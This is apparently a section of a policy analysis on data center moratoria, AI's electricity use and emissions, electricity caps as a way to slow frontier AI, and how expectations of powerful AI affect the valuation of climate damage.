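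#### What a pause gains and costs

If a developer hasn't yet bought the chips, delaying a one-gigawatt site by a year costs it about $1.1 billion in lost profit, or as little as $120 million if revenue is at the low end. The delay avoids about $770 million of damage, so its costs and benefits are roughly equal before counting what customers lose.

A pause could gain much more if officials used the time to write better rules. In the earlier comparison, running the site on wind, solar and batteries instead of new gas plants was worth about $450 million a year at $190 a ton. A rule that secured this for 15 years would be worth several times the lost profit. A pause that ends with the same rules gains little. Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, make a related point in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). Sterman,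 as quoted by MIT Sloan, thinks companies could avoid costly moratoria by being more open about their effects.

Opponents of pauses say they only shift data center construction to other places. Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) argues that demand for computing continues under a ban, so the facility "simply goes elsewhere." Lawyers quoted in Commercial Observer's *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses* expect New York to lose deals to other states. These are predictions from the first weeks after Hochul's order. They would be less accurate if other states copied New York, which industry advocates fear, according to *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026).

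The best evidence of such a move still comes from Singapore and Johor. The same computing causes about 50 percent more carbon dioxide in Johor than in Singapore. Nobody knows what share of the capacity Singapore refused moved to Johor, but the pause raised total emissions if the share was more than two thirds and lowered them if it was less.

Two common objections to pauses, that computing will move elsewhere and that society will lose it, also partly cancel out. The more computing moves, the less a pause cuts emissions, but the less computing society loses while the pause lasts.

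### Pacing AI by what it can do

Sam Altman said in September 2026 that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). When OpenAI and Anthropic publicly discussed how to pace AI in late 2026, both framed the question in terms of what models can do, not how much energy they use.

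The reasoning is sound, though incomplete. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous when it runs on solar power as when it runs on coal. If a model is safe, its emissions should be addressed with cleaner power rather than by making the model weaker.

The best reply is that climate is a minor cost only if governments act on it. In DICE-AI, climate costs offset 21 to 27 percent of AI's gains under current policy, and 1 to 4 percent under an optimal carbon tax. Leaving climate out of decisions about AI's pace therefore means relying on someone else to price carbon. AI companies also have an interest in leaving it out, since a debate about capability doesn't affect their use of gas turbines.

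### Electricity as a brake on frontier AI

Electricity is easy to measure, which is a big advantage in using it to slow AI. An inspector can find a gigawatt site in a satellite image and read its meter, while companies can game a capability score. Energy also limits how many AI chips are worth making, and Altman discussed why it is the binding constraint on chip-building in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*.

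Limiting new sites would slow the growth of total computing, but it would slow the development of the strongest models much less. A training run that kept a one-gigawatt site busy for 90 days would use about 2.2 terawatt-hours, or about 1 percent of the 210 terawatt-hours that AI-focused data centers may have used in 2025. If a government froze these data centers' total electricity use, companies would probably drop their least valuable services first and keep training. Over several years the freeze would slow development more, because those services help pay for training and because experiments also need computing.

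Rising efficiency also makes a fixed cap on electricity less restrictive. If the energy needed for a given task kept falling tenfold a year, the same electricity would run a hundred times as many of today's tasks after two years. Models wouldn't become a hundred times more capable, but a government would have to lower the cap every year to keep it equally restrictive.

A limit on the size of each site is even easier to get around. A site just below New York's threshold, drawing 49 megawatts for 100 days, would use about 118 gigawatt-hours, roughly 90 times the estimate for training GPT-3. Developers can also split a large job among several sites.

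Limits based on climate damage would stop slowing AI once developers built enough new nuclear, wind and solar plants to power it, but a safety limit has to hold whatever the power source. A pause based only on emissions or electricity bills could therefore end with no progress on safety. The Sanders bill deals with this by requiring both safety and environmental safeguards before construction resumes.

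### If powerful AI arrives soon

Some people who expect very powerful AI within a decade or two think distant climate damage therefore matters less. In their view, AI will either make people rich and capable enough to cope with warming or cause a catastrophe so large that sea levels in 2100 will hardly matter.

As a rough test of this argument, suppose that nine tenths of a ton's damage, in present value, occurs after 2040, and that there is an even chance that AI makes all of that later damage irrelevant. The value of a ton then falls by 45 percent, from $190 to about $105. Clean power still beats new gas plants in the earlier comparison, where the threshold was about $63. The chance that AI makes the later damage irrelevant would have to be about three in four to reverse that choice. Considering extinction risk alone, a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone by 2040 lowers the value of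 a ton only to about $173.

The argument is stronger if AI makes carbon removal cheap. If AI made it possible to take a ton of carbon dioxide out of the air for $100 in 2050, a ton emitted now would cost at most that $100, or about $62 today at a 2 percent discount rate, plus the harm it does before it is removed. But that holds only if someone pays for the removal.

The argument also doesn't apply to exhaust fumes or electricity bills, which harm people within months or years. Someone who expects powerful AI soon should worry relatively more about the turbines in Southaven and about protecting people from heat and floods over the next 20 years.

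The counterclaim is that faster growth makes emissions matter more. Sterman calls the emissions from AI-driven growth "the big issue," and in DICE-AI fast growth raises the social cost of carbon under current policy, even though future people are much richer. The original claim assumes that people use their new wealth to stop or undo the damage, while the counterclaim assumes that they keep today's policies.

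Wealth makes emission cuts easier to afford, but fast growth leaves less time to make them. If AI raised growth to 10 percent a year, the economy would double in about seven years, roughly as long as a new grid connection takes in many places. If a government waited for fast growth before pricing carbon, the economy would already have a lot of new fossil-fuel equipment by the time the rules took effect.
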